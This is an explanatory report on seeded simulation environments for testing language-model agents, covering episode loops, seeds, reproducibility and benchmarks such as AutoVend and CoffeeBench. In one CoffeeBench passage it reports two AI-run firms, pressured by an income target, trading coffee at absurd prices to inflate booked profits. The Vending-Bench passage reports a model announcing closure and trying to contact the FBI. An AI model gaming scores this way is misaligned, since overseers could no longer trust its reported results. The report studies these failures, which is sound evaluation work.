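# Seeded, Episodic Simulation Environments for Evaluating Language-Model Agents

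## Why agents are tested in simulated episodes

A seeded, episodic simulation environment is a program that models a small artificial world, such as a shop or an airline's booking desk, and scores an AI system that acts in it for a limited time. Each test, or episode, has a set start and end. The program generates chance events, such as the number of customers on a given day, from a recorded number called the seed, so anyone with the same program and seed can reproduce them. The AI system being tested is an agent, which consists of a large language model and its scaffold, the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls (the model's written requests to other programs) and manages its memory.

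### Answers and decisions

In a conventional test of a language model, the model answers a question and a marking rule compares its response with the expected one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as the main method for earlier models. The method is convenient because the questions are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't change how hard the next one is.

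Unlike the questions in an exam, an agent's decisions depend on one another. An agent that spends all its cash on Monday cannot restock on Tuesday, however well it reasons on Tuesday. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each action changes the state of the environment, which affects what the agent observes next and which results it can still reach. Mistakes can therefore compound. Some failures also have no counterpart in an exam. *Multi²* (2026), a paper on groups of cooperating agents, lists actions that violate the rules of the world, spirals of invalid actions, and failure to recover from a half-finished job.

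Evaluating an agent also means grading the result of its actions rather than only its final message. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A single success proves that the agent can do the task, but not how often it will succeed, which anyone relying on it needs to know. El Filali and Bedar (2026) therefore overstate the point in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* when they write that a single correct output "proves nothing".

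Simulated episodes can use a fixed set of tasks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) gives the example of Asuka-Bench, a set of 50 web-development tasks in which a coding agent revises its work after feedback from browser tests. Every agent starts from comparable conditions, but its later steps depend on its own work and the feedback it receives.

Running a real shop would give an agent's decisions real consequences, but *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites cost, danger, privacy and the fact that real events do not repeat as reasons against it. The last reason matters most for comparing agents. If two agents run the same real shop in successive weeks, they face different customers, and nobody can tell how much of the difference in takings came from the agents. A simulation can give both agents the same week. That week is only a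 model, however, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little work on how to check the fidelity of such models.

### The episode loop

The usual way to run such a test comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gave that field a common interface, and *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor. The interface has two main commands, "reset" and "step". "Reset" puts the world into a starting state and returns a first observation, and the agent responds with an action. "Step" carries out that action, moves the world forward, and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal that shows whether the episode is over. If it is not, the agent chooses another action.

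An episode is one run from reset to end, and a trajectory is the full record of its observations, model outputs and actions. With language-model agents, another program, the harness, starts the episodes, enforces the limits and records the scores. In Gymnasium, the simulation advances only when "step" is called, so a slow model loses no simulated time unless the designer counts its response time.

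An episode can end by termination or truncation, which the original Gym did not clearly separate. Termination depends on the state of the world, such as when the agent has won or gone bankrupt. Truncation happens when the tester's time limit stops an episode that could have continued. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a racing car. If the race terminates at the finish line, the driver can take a line through the last bend that would lead to a crash just afterwards, but if the test is only truncated there, the driver should keep the car on the road. Similarly, if a shop closes for good on day three, a shopkeeper who knows this should let the shelves run empty.

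The theory behind the loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components, and Gymnasium's version adds μ for the start:

- *S*, the set of states. A state is everything that is true of the world at one moment, including what the agent cannot see.
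- *A*, the set of actions.
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- *R*(*s*, *a*), the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- Ω, the set of possible observations.
- *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability that the agent observes *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*.
- μ, the probability distribution from which "reset" draws the first state.

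"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation *o* but never the state *s*. It therefore needs a memory, because two states that look alike may require different actions. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and stays where it is if a wall blocks it. At first it assigns a probability of one third to each of the three identical cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now probably in cell 4, although its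 latest observation alone would fit any of the three cells.

Such a distribution over states is called a belief state. A language-model agent usually conditions its next action on its history (the text of earlier observations and actions), or on whatever part of that text the scaffold has kept, rather than computing a belief state. In the corridor, a single move can both change the world and yield information, and Kaelbling and colleagues stress that this is true of actions in general.

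### Three days in a shop

For example, an invented shop sells bottled water for three days. It opens with five bottles and 20 coins. Each bottle costs the shop 2 coins and sells for 4. Orders placed in the morning arrive the next morning, and the score is the number of coins the shop has on the last evening.

Planning means ordering stock before demand is known and working back from the end of the episode, since an order placed on day three arrives after the episode is over and the money is lost. The agent can restock only through the ordering tool, so tool use means writing an order in the form the tool accepts, reading the reply and noticing a refusal. Iterative refinement means treating the first order as a guess and using the first day's sales to correct the second. Those sales are an imperfect guide to demand because if all five bottles sell on day one, the sales report is the same whether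 six people came or nine.

Current agents have trouble with all of this. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models each ran a simulated network of vending machines for 180 days, and four of the five ended on average with less than a simple rule-based program. In one planning failure, the model Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times within five weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of them. In another run, after reading that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, Kimi K3 sent 49 restocking requests, and the simulator rejected every one because the particular products were short. GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units of a product four times when only three remained. It corrected itself but did not learn from the error, and it made the same four requests five days later. Shi and colleagues picked these cases by reading trajectories, and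 they do not estimate how common such failures are.

### Seeds

The functions *T*, *O* and μ give probabilities, but a running simulation has to produce a specific number of customers on a given morning. It chooses that number with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that computes a sequence of random-looking numbers determined entirely by the first one, called the seed.

A toy pseudorandom number generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. From seed 7, the first step gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next two numbers are 1 and 8. From seed 14, the same rule gives 9, 0 and 3. Real generators use better formulas and far larger numbers, but they also always produce the same sequence from the same seed.

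Suppose the three numbers are how many customers come on each of the three days, and each customer wants one bottle. A bold agent orders ten bottles on the first morning, a cautious agent orders three, and neither orders again.

| Seed | Customers on days 1, 2 and 3 | Bold agent's final cash | Cautious agent's final cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6, 1, 8 | 56 | 46 |
| 14 | 9, 0, 3 | 32 | 46 |

Bold play earns more coins than cautious play on seed 7, but fewer on seed 14. Rerunning seed 7 gives exactly 56 and 46 coins every time, so someone who tests only that seed may conclude that bold play is better in general.

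These two agents follow fixed rules. A language model usually adds randomness of its own, because it picks each next piece of text by a random draw. It therefore helps to distinguish the world seed, which controls the environment's chance events, from an agent seed, which controls the model's sampling if the provider allows one to be set. In practice, runs can still vary when both seeds are fixed.

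Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the problem with seeds well before language-model agents existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017, presented at a 2018 conference), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm (TRPO) ten times to make a simulated two-legged figure called HalfCheetah run, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The paper reports only one of the 126 possible splits, so it establishes that seeds alone can produce such a misleading difference, but not how often they do. The result was still uncomfortable for the field because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson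 and colleagues had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

In that earlier case, the seeds also affected the algorithm's training. An agent evaluation normally uses a finished model, and the seeds vary only what happens during the test, but the same statistical pitfall applies.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

"Reproducible" can mean at least three things here. A run is reproducible if a second execution yields the same trajectory, action for action. A score is reproducible if fresh runs score within the stated error of the old result. A conclusion is reproducible if the finding, for example that one agent manages shops better than another, holds up again, possibly in other worlds and with other software.

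*Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) draws a similar distinction between methods, results and inferential reproducibility, using terms from *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016). Its standard for results reproducibility is somewhat stricter than getting the same score again, because a new implementation of the method must produce statistically similar values.

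A benchmark score can stay nearly the same across runs even though no two runs are identical. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing models, ran six models through 200 cases three times, with a different random seed each time. The best model scored 92.11, 92.02 and 91.75. The largest standard deviation among the six was 1.34 points, and the ranking never changed. Scores on other benchmarks vary much more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a mean of 69.4%. Both the agent and the language model that graded it, which wrote new criteria each time, contributed to the spread. Two teams could honestly publish the highest and lowest of these scores, and without an error range their results would seem to contradict each other.

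A conclusion about a model can hold across repeated runs even when its score varies widely. Shi and colleagues ran every model three times in the same world with the same seed. The standard deviation of Kimi K3's final assets was 45.6% of their mean, so one run is a poor predictor of the next. Kimi K3 still finished below the simple rule-based program in all three runs.

The stricter kinds do not guarantee the looser ones either. The bold and cautious shopkeepers' results repeat exactly on seed 7, but that one seed does not support a general conclusion about them. Bouthillier and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They ranked eight network designs on a simple set of handwritten digits, and the order changed considerably from one seed to the next. The order was more stable on a harder set of images, but they could not have learned this from a single seed. They warn that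 fixing a seed "can inadvertently limit the conclusions to this specific seed".

When a study can't be rerun, it is sometimes still possible to check its conclusion. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, compared eight model variants on a task of inferring the structure of prompts. Within ten weeks the providers had withdrawn four of them, so nobody can rerun the study as specified. Sarkar could still test how much the ranking depended on the particular prompts by repeatedly resampling them. The bottom two models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the samples, but the top two did so in only 68% each. The study is therefore good evidence about which model was worst, but rather weak evidence about which was best.

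## How an episode is built: world, tools, feedback and scoring

AutoVend, the vending-machine simulation from October 2026, is a convenient example because Shi and colleagues publish its rules, its instructions to the agent and its list of tools. The agent manages 20 machines at worksites, campuses, residential buildings, offices and commercial venues such as hotels, all stocked from one warehouse. It starts with 40,000 yuan, empty shelves and a catalogue of 1,372 products, and has 180 simulated days to increase its wealth.

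### A day in AutoVend

Every day runs in the same order. Due deliveries reach the warehouse, and the simulator charges rent and fixed fees. The agent then receives a summary of its cash, recent profit, stock and sales at each machine. It can look up records, order goods, change prices and send staff to fill machines, within a daily limit on interactions. When it calls the tool that ends the day, the simulator computes what customers bought, settles the sales and the cost of the staff visits, and starts the next day. The agent therefore sets prices and stock before it knows the day's demand.

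The simulator computes that demand in two steps. It first gives each product on each machine an attraction, *w*:

*w* = *b* × √*F* × min(1, *q*/5) × (*p*/*r*)^(−*ε*) × *E*

- *b* is the product's basic appeal on that machine.
- *F* is the share of the machine's capacity that is full.
- *q* is the number of units of the product on the shelf.
- *p* is the price the agent has set, and *r* is a reference price.
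- *ε* is the price elasticity, which measures how strongly customers react to price. It lies between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the type of site.
- *E* is the effect of temperature, rain and holidays.

Suppose a machine is half full, has two units of a drink left, and charges 10% more than the reference price at a site with an elasticity of 3. The three factors are then 0.71, 0.40 and 0.75, so the drink has about 21% of the attraction it would have on a full machine with five units at the reference price.

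The simulator then adds up the attractions of all the products on the machine to get *W*, and compares this with *U*, the weight of buying nothing. The number of purchase attempts is a random draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with this mean:

*ξ* × *U* × *W* / (*U* + *W*)

Better stocking has diminishing returns. If *W* equals *U*, doubling *W* raises the mean by only a third. The multiplier *ξ* averages one but changes randomly from day to day, and a good day makes a good next day somewhat more likely. With the published settings, its standard deviation works out at about 60%. A machine that averages 12 purchases a day would then have a standard deviation of about 8, so the agent can learn little from a single day's sales. As in the water shop, demand beyond what the shelf holds is lost, and the agent does not see it.

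Shi and colleagues fitted AutoVend's product appeal and demand volume to six months of sales from 99 real vending machines. In a test on eight later weeks, the model reproduced total sales to within 0.7%. Its weekly errors for individual machines added up to 47% of sales, against 56% for a forecast that carried forward each machine's recent average. They set the price elasticities and weather effects themselves and did not check them against data, so AutoVend is a more trustworthy test of stocking than of pricing.

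The score is the agent's net assets on the last day: its cash plus the purchase cost of every unexpired unit on a shelf, in the warehouse or on its way there. Buying stock doesn't change the score at first, because it turns cash into goods of equal value. Sales above cost raise the score, while rent, staff visits, fines and spoiled goods lower it. An order on the last day would leave the score unchanged in AutoVend, but it lowered the score in the three-day water shop, which counted only coins.

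### Planning, tool use and refinement

AutoVend tests how well an agent plans around delays and irreversible spending. The agent pays when it places an order, the goods take three days to arrive (though according to the instructions this can vary), and the agent has no tool for returning them to the supplier. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and each expired unit sold brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. A staff visit costs 35 yuan per machine per day regardless of how much work the staff do, so a good plan combines many small jobs into one visit. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent staff to a campus machine on two consecutive days. The machine had earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit between the visits, and the second visit added only four units.

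The environment tests tool use by giving the agent partial information and rejecting invalid actions. Of the 18 tools, 13 handle remote work such as ordering, pricing and looking up records, three move goods on site, and two read and write a notebook. The morning summary gives only totals, so the agent must query the records to see individual products. It can order or restock up to 100 items in one request. The simulator checks each item separately, carries out the valid ones and returns the others with a reason. An agent that doesn't read the reply may treat empty shelves as stocked. Kimi K3 had 49 restocking requests rejected because it relied on the warehouse total. Rejections carry no penalty, so tool errors lower the score only through lost sales and wasted time.

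To refine its policy, the agent needs feedback that gives it reason to change that policy. Demand is unknown at the start, and the agent can estimate it only from sales that its own prices and stock have influenced. It also has to remember what it has learned. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffold compacts it by replacing older text with a summary. This does not change the notebook, which holds up to 6,000 characters.

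Shi and colleagues looked for improvement by comparing days 16–45 with days 136–165. Daily growth in assets fell in 13 of the 15 model runs. This is weak evidence that the agents failed to learn, because the season and the state of their stock had changed too, as Shi and colleagues point out.

The final results, from three runs per model in one world, were as follows:

| Agent | Mean final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
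|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 11.0% |
| Rule-based program | 211.0 | none (one run) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 11.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 45.6% |

The rule-based program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks weekly up to a target level, and tries small price changes. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat it and none of the other 12 runs did, which is a clear result for this world despite the small number of runs. Across three worlds with different seeds, the program averaged 208.7 thousand yuan with a standard deviation of only 1.1%. This suggests that chance differences between worlds matter little for a steady policy, and that most of the models' much larger spread probably came from their own decisions. However, chance could affect an erratic policy more, and none of the models played in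 a second world.

### Other designs put chance in other places

An earlier vending simulation had far less control over its world. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) gave an agent one machine and 500 dollars, and charged it 2 dollars a day. The agent found wholesalers with a web search engine and emailed them, and another language model wrote the replies using information from the live web, so recording a seed would not have been enough to reproduce the same suppliers. Runs ended after 2,000 messages rather than a fixed number of days, so an agent that did more each day had fewer days to earn money.

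Each run started with 500 dollars, which counted toward the final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged 2,218 dollars over five runs, while the one person who tried the task reached 844 dollars in five hours. The model's worst run ended at 476 dollars. In its shortest run, it tried to stock goods before they had arrived, concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson report that every model had runs that went off course, and that these failures did not cluster around the point where the model's context filled up.

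That result is now mainly of historical interest. All 15 model runs in AutoVend finished above their starting capital, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete. Shi and colleagues also group YC-Bench (2026), a test of long-term planning, with other simulations that run for a set span of calendar time while costs build up whether or not the agent acts.

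Competitors can be language models too. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The model under evaluation runs one roaster for 90 days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The firms exchange messages and offers, and each tries to maximise its own net income. Almost every command takes 30 simulated minutes of a ten-hour business day, so an agent can issue at most 20 a day, and reading a report uses as much time as making an offer. In AutoVend, by contrast, looking something up takes no simulated time.

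The seed in CoffeeBench controls events such as weather and swings in consumer demand, but not what the five rival firms write to one another. Even an agent with fixed rules therefore gets different results from run to run. The scripted roaster earned an average of 3,163 dollars over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3,475 dollars, or about half the firm's starting cash. The equivalent figure for AutoVend's rule-based program is about 6%. The three CoffeeBench runs also used different seeds, so the rivals may not account for all the difference.

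This spread affects how reliable the ranking is. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned 15,925 dollars and GPT-6 Astra 14,369, far more than the scripted roaster. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished less than 700 dollars below the scripted roaster, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with three runs.

A score against live opponents also depends on who the opponents are. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, and the farmers lowered their prices until it paid about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also ran the farms, at a lower effort setting. Sugiura and colleagues think the gain was largely a transfer from the farmers, and expect such tactics to work less well in a market with more than two buyers.

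At the other extreme, some worlds involve no chance once the episode has begun, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built one such environment, WebStep, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. It has ten imitation websites and 1,800 tasks, such as adding a certain bag to a shopping cart. Each task has its own world seed, from which a generator creates the products, messages or user profiles on the site. The generator makes sure that exactly one item meets all the task's conditions. In many tasks it also adds near misses, which look right in the search results but differ from the target only in a detail on their own page, such as the seller.

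Designers can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of near misses. When it rose from one to three, the two strongest agents kept about 90% of their success at finding the target, while the other four lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. A WebStep score is an average over many small worlds, so one lucky world cannot determine it. The tradeoff is that an episode lasts at most 50 turns and the site changes only when the agent acts, so WebStep cannot show whether an agent would keep a business going for half a year.

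### Refinement within an episode and learning across episodes

An AutoVend agent that corrects its March orders after poor sales in February is refining its policy within an episode. It still has February's unsold stock, and it has less cash because of those poor sales. When an agent learns across episodes, the world returns to its starting state each time, and only the agent's notes or changes to its scaffold carry over.

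Long single runs allow direct measurement of the first kind. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, contains 134 tasks on which an agent can work for at least 12 hours. The agent can test its work locally as often as it likes and submit it to a separate judge that applies hidden tests. The judge also scores the current state of the work at fixed intervals without informing the agent. These scores form a curve of progress over time and keep the measurement separate from the feedback.

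Averaged over all the tasks, each of five models followed an S-shaped curve closely:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the working time, *S*ₘₐₓ the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 the time at which the agent reaches half the ceiling, and *β* the steepness of the rise. The fit gives little information about any single episode, because individual curves have long plateaus and sudden jumps. The curve tracks the best score so far, which cannot fall, so it does not show any later damage to the work. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost equally well.

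Measuring learning across episodes requires knowing how the agent would have done without practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes this comparison in its board-game test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The test uses a little-known card-based game that models are unlikely to have memorised. An agent plays the same opening section ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the score is the number of objectives completed, out of 21, in the better of the last two. The agent may keep notes, which are its only dependable way of retaining details when the scaffold compacts the conversation.

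A strong model might score high here from the start, without learning anything. Epoch AI therefore also runs the model with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the difference between the two results. Around the time of an outside audit in July 2026, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored higher on average than the median human player and have occasionally matched the best human player. The comparison shows that practice helps, but it does not separate the effect of the notes from that of the compaction summaries.

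GPT-6 Astra also learned to use one card to avoid much of the planning around travel and fatigue. Epoch AI considered this legitimate play, and the best human player had used the same card, but it banned the card in September 2026 so that the test would measure broader learning. A drawback of the ban is that finding a dominant strategy through practice is also a form of learning. Most older models still have scores from before the ban, although checks on several models found no significant effect.

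An agent can also carry learning forward by rewriting its own scaffold. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue et al., 2026) studies agents that revise their prompts, tools and memory routines after each batch of tasks, while the underlying model stays the same. (The paper calls these parts the "harness", which means something different in this report.) It freezes copies of the agent along the way and tests them on tasks not used in the revisions.

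The best of three revision methods raised the success rate from 40.0% to 49.1% on 55 unseen tasks of the same kind, and from 22.5% to 28.8% on 80 tasks from other fields. Each gain amounts to five tasks, which is modest given that the unrevised agent's score on 35 validation tasks varied from 37.1% to 42.9% between runs.

The agent did not improve steadily during the run. Zheng and colleagues retested it on its 80 training tasks after each of five rounds. It solved 34 tasks at the start and 43 at the end, but only 6 after the fourth round, because a revision had broken the code that assembled its messages. The fifth round fixed the code. If the experiment had stopped after the fourth round, the method would have appeared to make the agent worse.

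### End-state scores and step-level measures

A final sum of money combines hundreds of decisions into one number that is easy to compare, but that number depends on how the designers value whatever the agent still owns at the end. AutoVend counts unexpired goods at full cost, so slow-moving stock can score as well as cash. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule in its simulated export shop, counting leftover stock at 85% of its cost and unpaid customer bills at 97%. CoffeeBench marks leftover stock down to recent market prices if these are below cost.

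Such accounting details can change how agents behave. In a separate experiment, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would lose their role unless they reached an income target, and switched off the final revaluation of stock. Two firms run by GPT-6 Astra then sold each other a kilogram of raw coffee, worth about 7 dollars, for 12,000 dollars. Each booked a profit of almost 12,000 dollars, while the coffee it had bought stayed on its books at the inflated price. They made such trades in all three runs without revaluation and in one of three with it. Even with revaluation, they found a way to influence the market price it used.

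Step-level measures show where an episode succeeded or failed. On WebStep, three small agents had similar overall success rates, between 34.4% and 37.1%. Chung and colleagues found differences by splitting each task into finding the right item and then taking the right action on it. UI-TARS found the item more often than GUI-Owl (49.2% against 43.3%) but was less likely to complete the task after finding it (73.9% against 78.6%). A developer would need to fix different things in the two agents.

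The details of such measures need as much scrutiny as a final score. WebStep counts a task as complete if the agent reaches the right item and gathers enough information to act, even if it never takes the final action. Chung and colleagues adopted this rule because some models regularly stopped just short of the end. The rule can therefore pass an agent that finds a flight but doesn't book it, which is a failure for a user who wanted the flight booked.

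A measure of one skill can also mislead because it depends on the situation the agent has created. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol earned by far the most but had the worst pricing result. It lost about 30 yuan of expected profit per machine per day by not charging the best prices for the goods on its shelves, while no other model lost more than 4.22. An agent with emptier shelves has less to misprice, which may explain part of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest waste, at 0.16%, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all site-days.

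### Scripted baselines

A score in dollars has no natural zero or pass mark, so designers compare it with the scores of simple programs run in the same world. The simplest program does nothing. In CoffeeBench, a roaster that only waits loses $2,806 in every run, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's average loss of $210 is still better than inaction. A program that follows sensible fixed rules is harder to beat, and comparing against it shows whether a language model adds anything to what an ordinary program could do at far lower cost.

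Expert scripts can also indicate how much room agents have to improve. Business Arena gives an agent 80,000 dollars and 30 days to run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. Pan and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten runs each in the same world. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average final net worth, at 188,488 dollars, and 51% of all runs lost money. The best scripted strategy ended with 436,195 dollars, including starting capital. It used only information that the agents could also see, but its designers knew how the world worked, and it was the best of a library of scripts. Much better results are therefore possible, but the script's result is not a standard for what a newcomer to that market should achieve.

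Scripts are useful for testing the world as well as the agents. If a crude trick scores well, the simulation rewards the wrong thing. Pan and colleagues compared three pricing rules over ten seeds and left the rest of the strategy unchanged:

| Pricing rule | Average orders | Average final net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Balances costs, competitors' prices and sales | not given | $144,069 |
| Extreme markup | 48 | $93,806 |
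| Close to purchase cost | 573 | $35,697 |

The balanced rule won, as it should. But checks like this rule out only the tricks the designers thought of, and an agent may find others, as the coffee roasters did.

### Ruin, runaway success and variance

The bankruptcy rule affects what an episode measures and how much its score varies. A Vending-Bench run ends if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row, and a CoffeeBench run ends if the evaluated firm goes bankrupt. Under either rule, an early mistake can end the run before later decisions can be tested. In AutoVend, the run continues without interest charges even if cash falls below zero, so every run provides 180 days of data. Real lenders are stricter, and an agent that does well under this rule may not have learned to keep a reserve.

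A money score has no upper limit, and profits can compound because they pay for more stock. A few very good runs can then dominate an average. Suppose five runs each start with 500 dollars, and four end at 500 while the fifth ends at 9,000. The mean is 2,200 dollars, although no run ended near that figure and the typical run made nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average in Vending-Bench is somewhat like this, since only three of its five runs increased its net worth.

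Business Arena shows the same tension with more data. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean but also the largest standard deviation, 66,641 dollars, and one of its ten runs ended below the starting capital. GPT-5.5 averaged only 117,481 dollars, but its standard deviation was 18,816 dollars and it never lost money, so an owner with a single shop might prefer it.

Across all 150 runs, differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%. Pan and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.626 for a single run and 0.944 for a ten-run average, where 1 would mean that chance played no part. Both estimates apply only to the one world they used.

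Scores with a fixed range limit how much one extreme result can affect the average. Each WebStep task scores either zero or one, so no single episode can shift the average over 1,800 tasks by more than 0.06 percentage points. However, these scores can't measure improvement beyond their maximum. The best human player of Earthborne Rangers has already reached all 21 objectives, so an agent that played better would get the same score.

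## What a seed fixes, and how two runs with the same seed drift apart

One seed can determine both how an episode starts and what goes wrong during it. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven connected applications, including a chat service, a shop, a flight booking site and a stock market. At the start of an episode, a generator uses the recorded seed to sample the starting state from a large store of invented users, messages and share listings. Contacts and user permissions can therefore differ between seeds, while the applications and their rules stay the same. The same seed also produces failed tool calls and network delays during the episode.

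Other environments use the seed to set the task itself, as in WebStep, or customer demand, as in AutoVend by Shi and colleagues. Some events are not random, so the seed doesn't affect them. In *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated set of apps, a designer can schedule a friend's message to arrive one minute after the start.

The seed does not fix the agent's actions. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation of language-model characters on a grid, is deterministic only given the characters' actions. Incidental details can also vary, so ComplexMCP's scoring rule ignores timestamps and randomly generated identifiers, which do not affect whether the work is correct.

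### The program behind the seed

The events a seed produces depend on the program that uses it. The toy generator described earlier gives 6, 1 and 8 customers from seed 7. Suppose a developer adds weather to the water shop, and the program draws one number for the weather before it draws the customers. The program uses the 6 for the weather, so the customers become 1, 8 and 11. The bold agent finishes with 60 coins instead of 56, although the recorded seed is still 7.

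A new version of a library can have the same effect if it changes the generator or the method that turns the generator's output into a count of customers. A useful record therefore includes the version of the code, the version of every library that draws random numbers, and any data the program samples from. A language model generated ComplexMCP's store of users and messages, so a team that kept the seed but lost the store could not rebuild the same episodes.

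The order of random calls also matters, and it can change even when the code does not. A program that runs several parts at once may give the next random number to whichever part reaches its call first. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a related problem with Python's hash seed, which affects the order of some collections. Python picks a new hash seed at each start unless the user sets one. A security benchmark had left it unset, so the order of the agent's tool list changed between starts, and some verdicts changed with it. On a server that otherwise repeated its results exactly, rerunning 400 cases with the same hash seed changed no verdicts. On a server that handled requests in batches, which adds its own variation, rerunning with the same seed changed 1.4–6.3% of verdicts across four agents, while using a new seed changed 6.7–15.1%.

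*ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memories, stores a fingerprint of each run's code, dispatch table, schedule of changes to the world and seed, and compares two runs only if their fingerprints match. This fixes the world but not the model's sampling, so a rerun should reproduce the distribution of scores but not any individual run.

### One extra tool call

Even with identical code and libraries, two agents can face different random events under the same seed. Many simulations use a single random stream, and each part of the program takes the next number whenever it needs one.

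In the water shop, suppose both agents have plenty of stock and charge 4 coins a bottle. The program multiplies a draw by ten and drops the fraction to get the number of customers that day. The stream begins 0.12, 0.81, 0.44. On the first morning, agent A looks up a supplier's prices with a tool that fails if its draw is below 0.10. Agent B does not use the tool.

| Event | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
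| Supplier tool | 0.12, so it works | not called |
| Demand on day 1 | 0.81, 8 customers | 0.12, 1 customer |
| Demand on day 2 | 0.44, 4 customers | 0.81, 8 customers |

Agent A takes 32 coins on the first day and agent B takes 4. If agent A doesn't use the supplier's prices, the whole 28-coin gap comes from its position in the stream. Rerunning the test would not expose the problem, because both runs repeat exactly.

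This doesn't favor either agent in the long run. Each agent's numbers are as random as the other's, so their averages over many seeds remain correct. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) makes this point about simulations in general. But the comparison on a single seed becomes less precise. Common random numbers are supposed to give both agents the same draw for the same event, so that much of the luck cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. If the streams are out of step, less of it cancels. The two results can even tend to move in opposite directions, in which case sharing a seed makes the difference noisier than using separate seeds would.

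A skipped draw can cause the same shift as an extra action. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, a program checks whether person 1 catches a disease and, if so, draws an incubation time. It then checks person 2. Without a vaccine, person 1 uses the first two draws and person 2 gets the third. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation time and person 2 gets the second draw. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change whether person 2 falls ill, even though the model includes no effect of one on the other.

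Two runs can drift apart even if their agents make the same number of calls. Some methods of sampling from a Poisson distribution use more underlying random numbers when the mean is higher. If an agent raises expected demand by cutting its prices, the program may use more of the stream to compute that day's sales, which shifts every later draw.

Liu and Lu (2026) found evidence of the problem in agent environments too. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, they reproduced 42 of 71 recorded runs under strict checks using the declared seed alone, but 68 when they reset the generator before every interaction.

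### Giving every event its own draw

An older partial remedy is to keep separate random-number streams for different kinds of events, such as tool failures and demand. Agent A's tool call then doesn't affect the draws for demand, but it still shifts the draws for every later tool failure. Designers also have to foresee which events might disturb each other.

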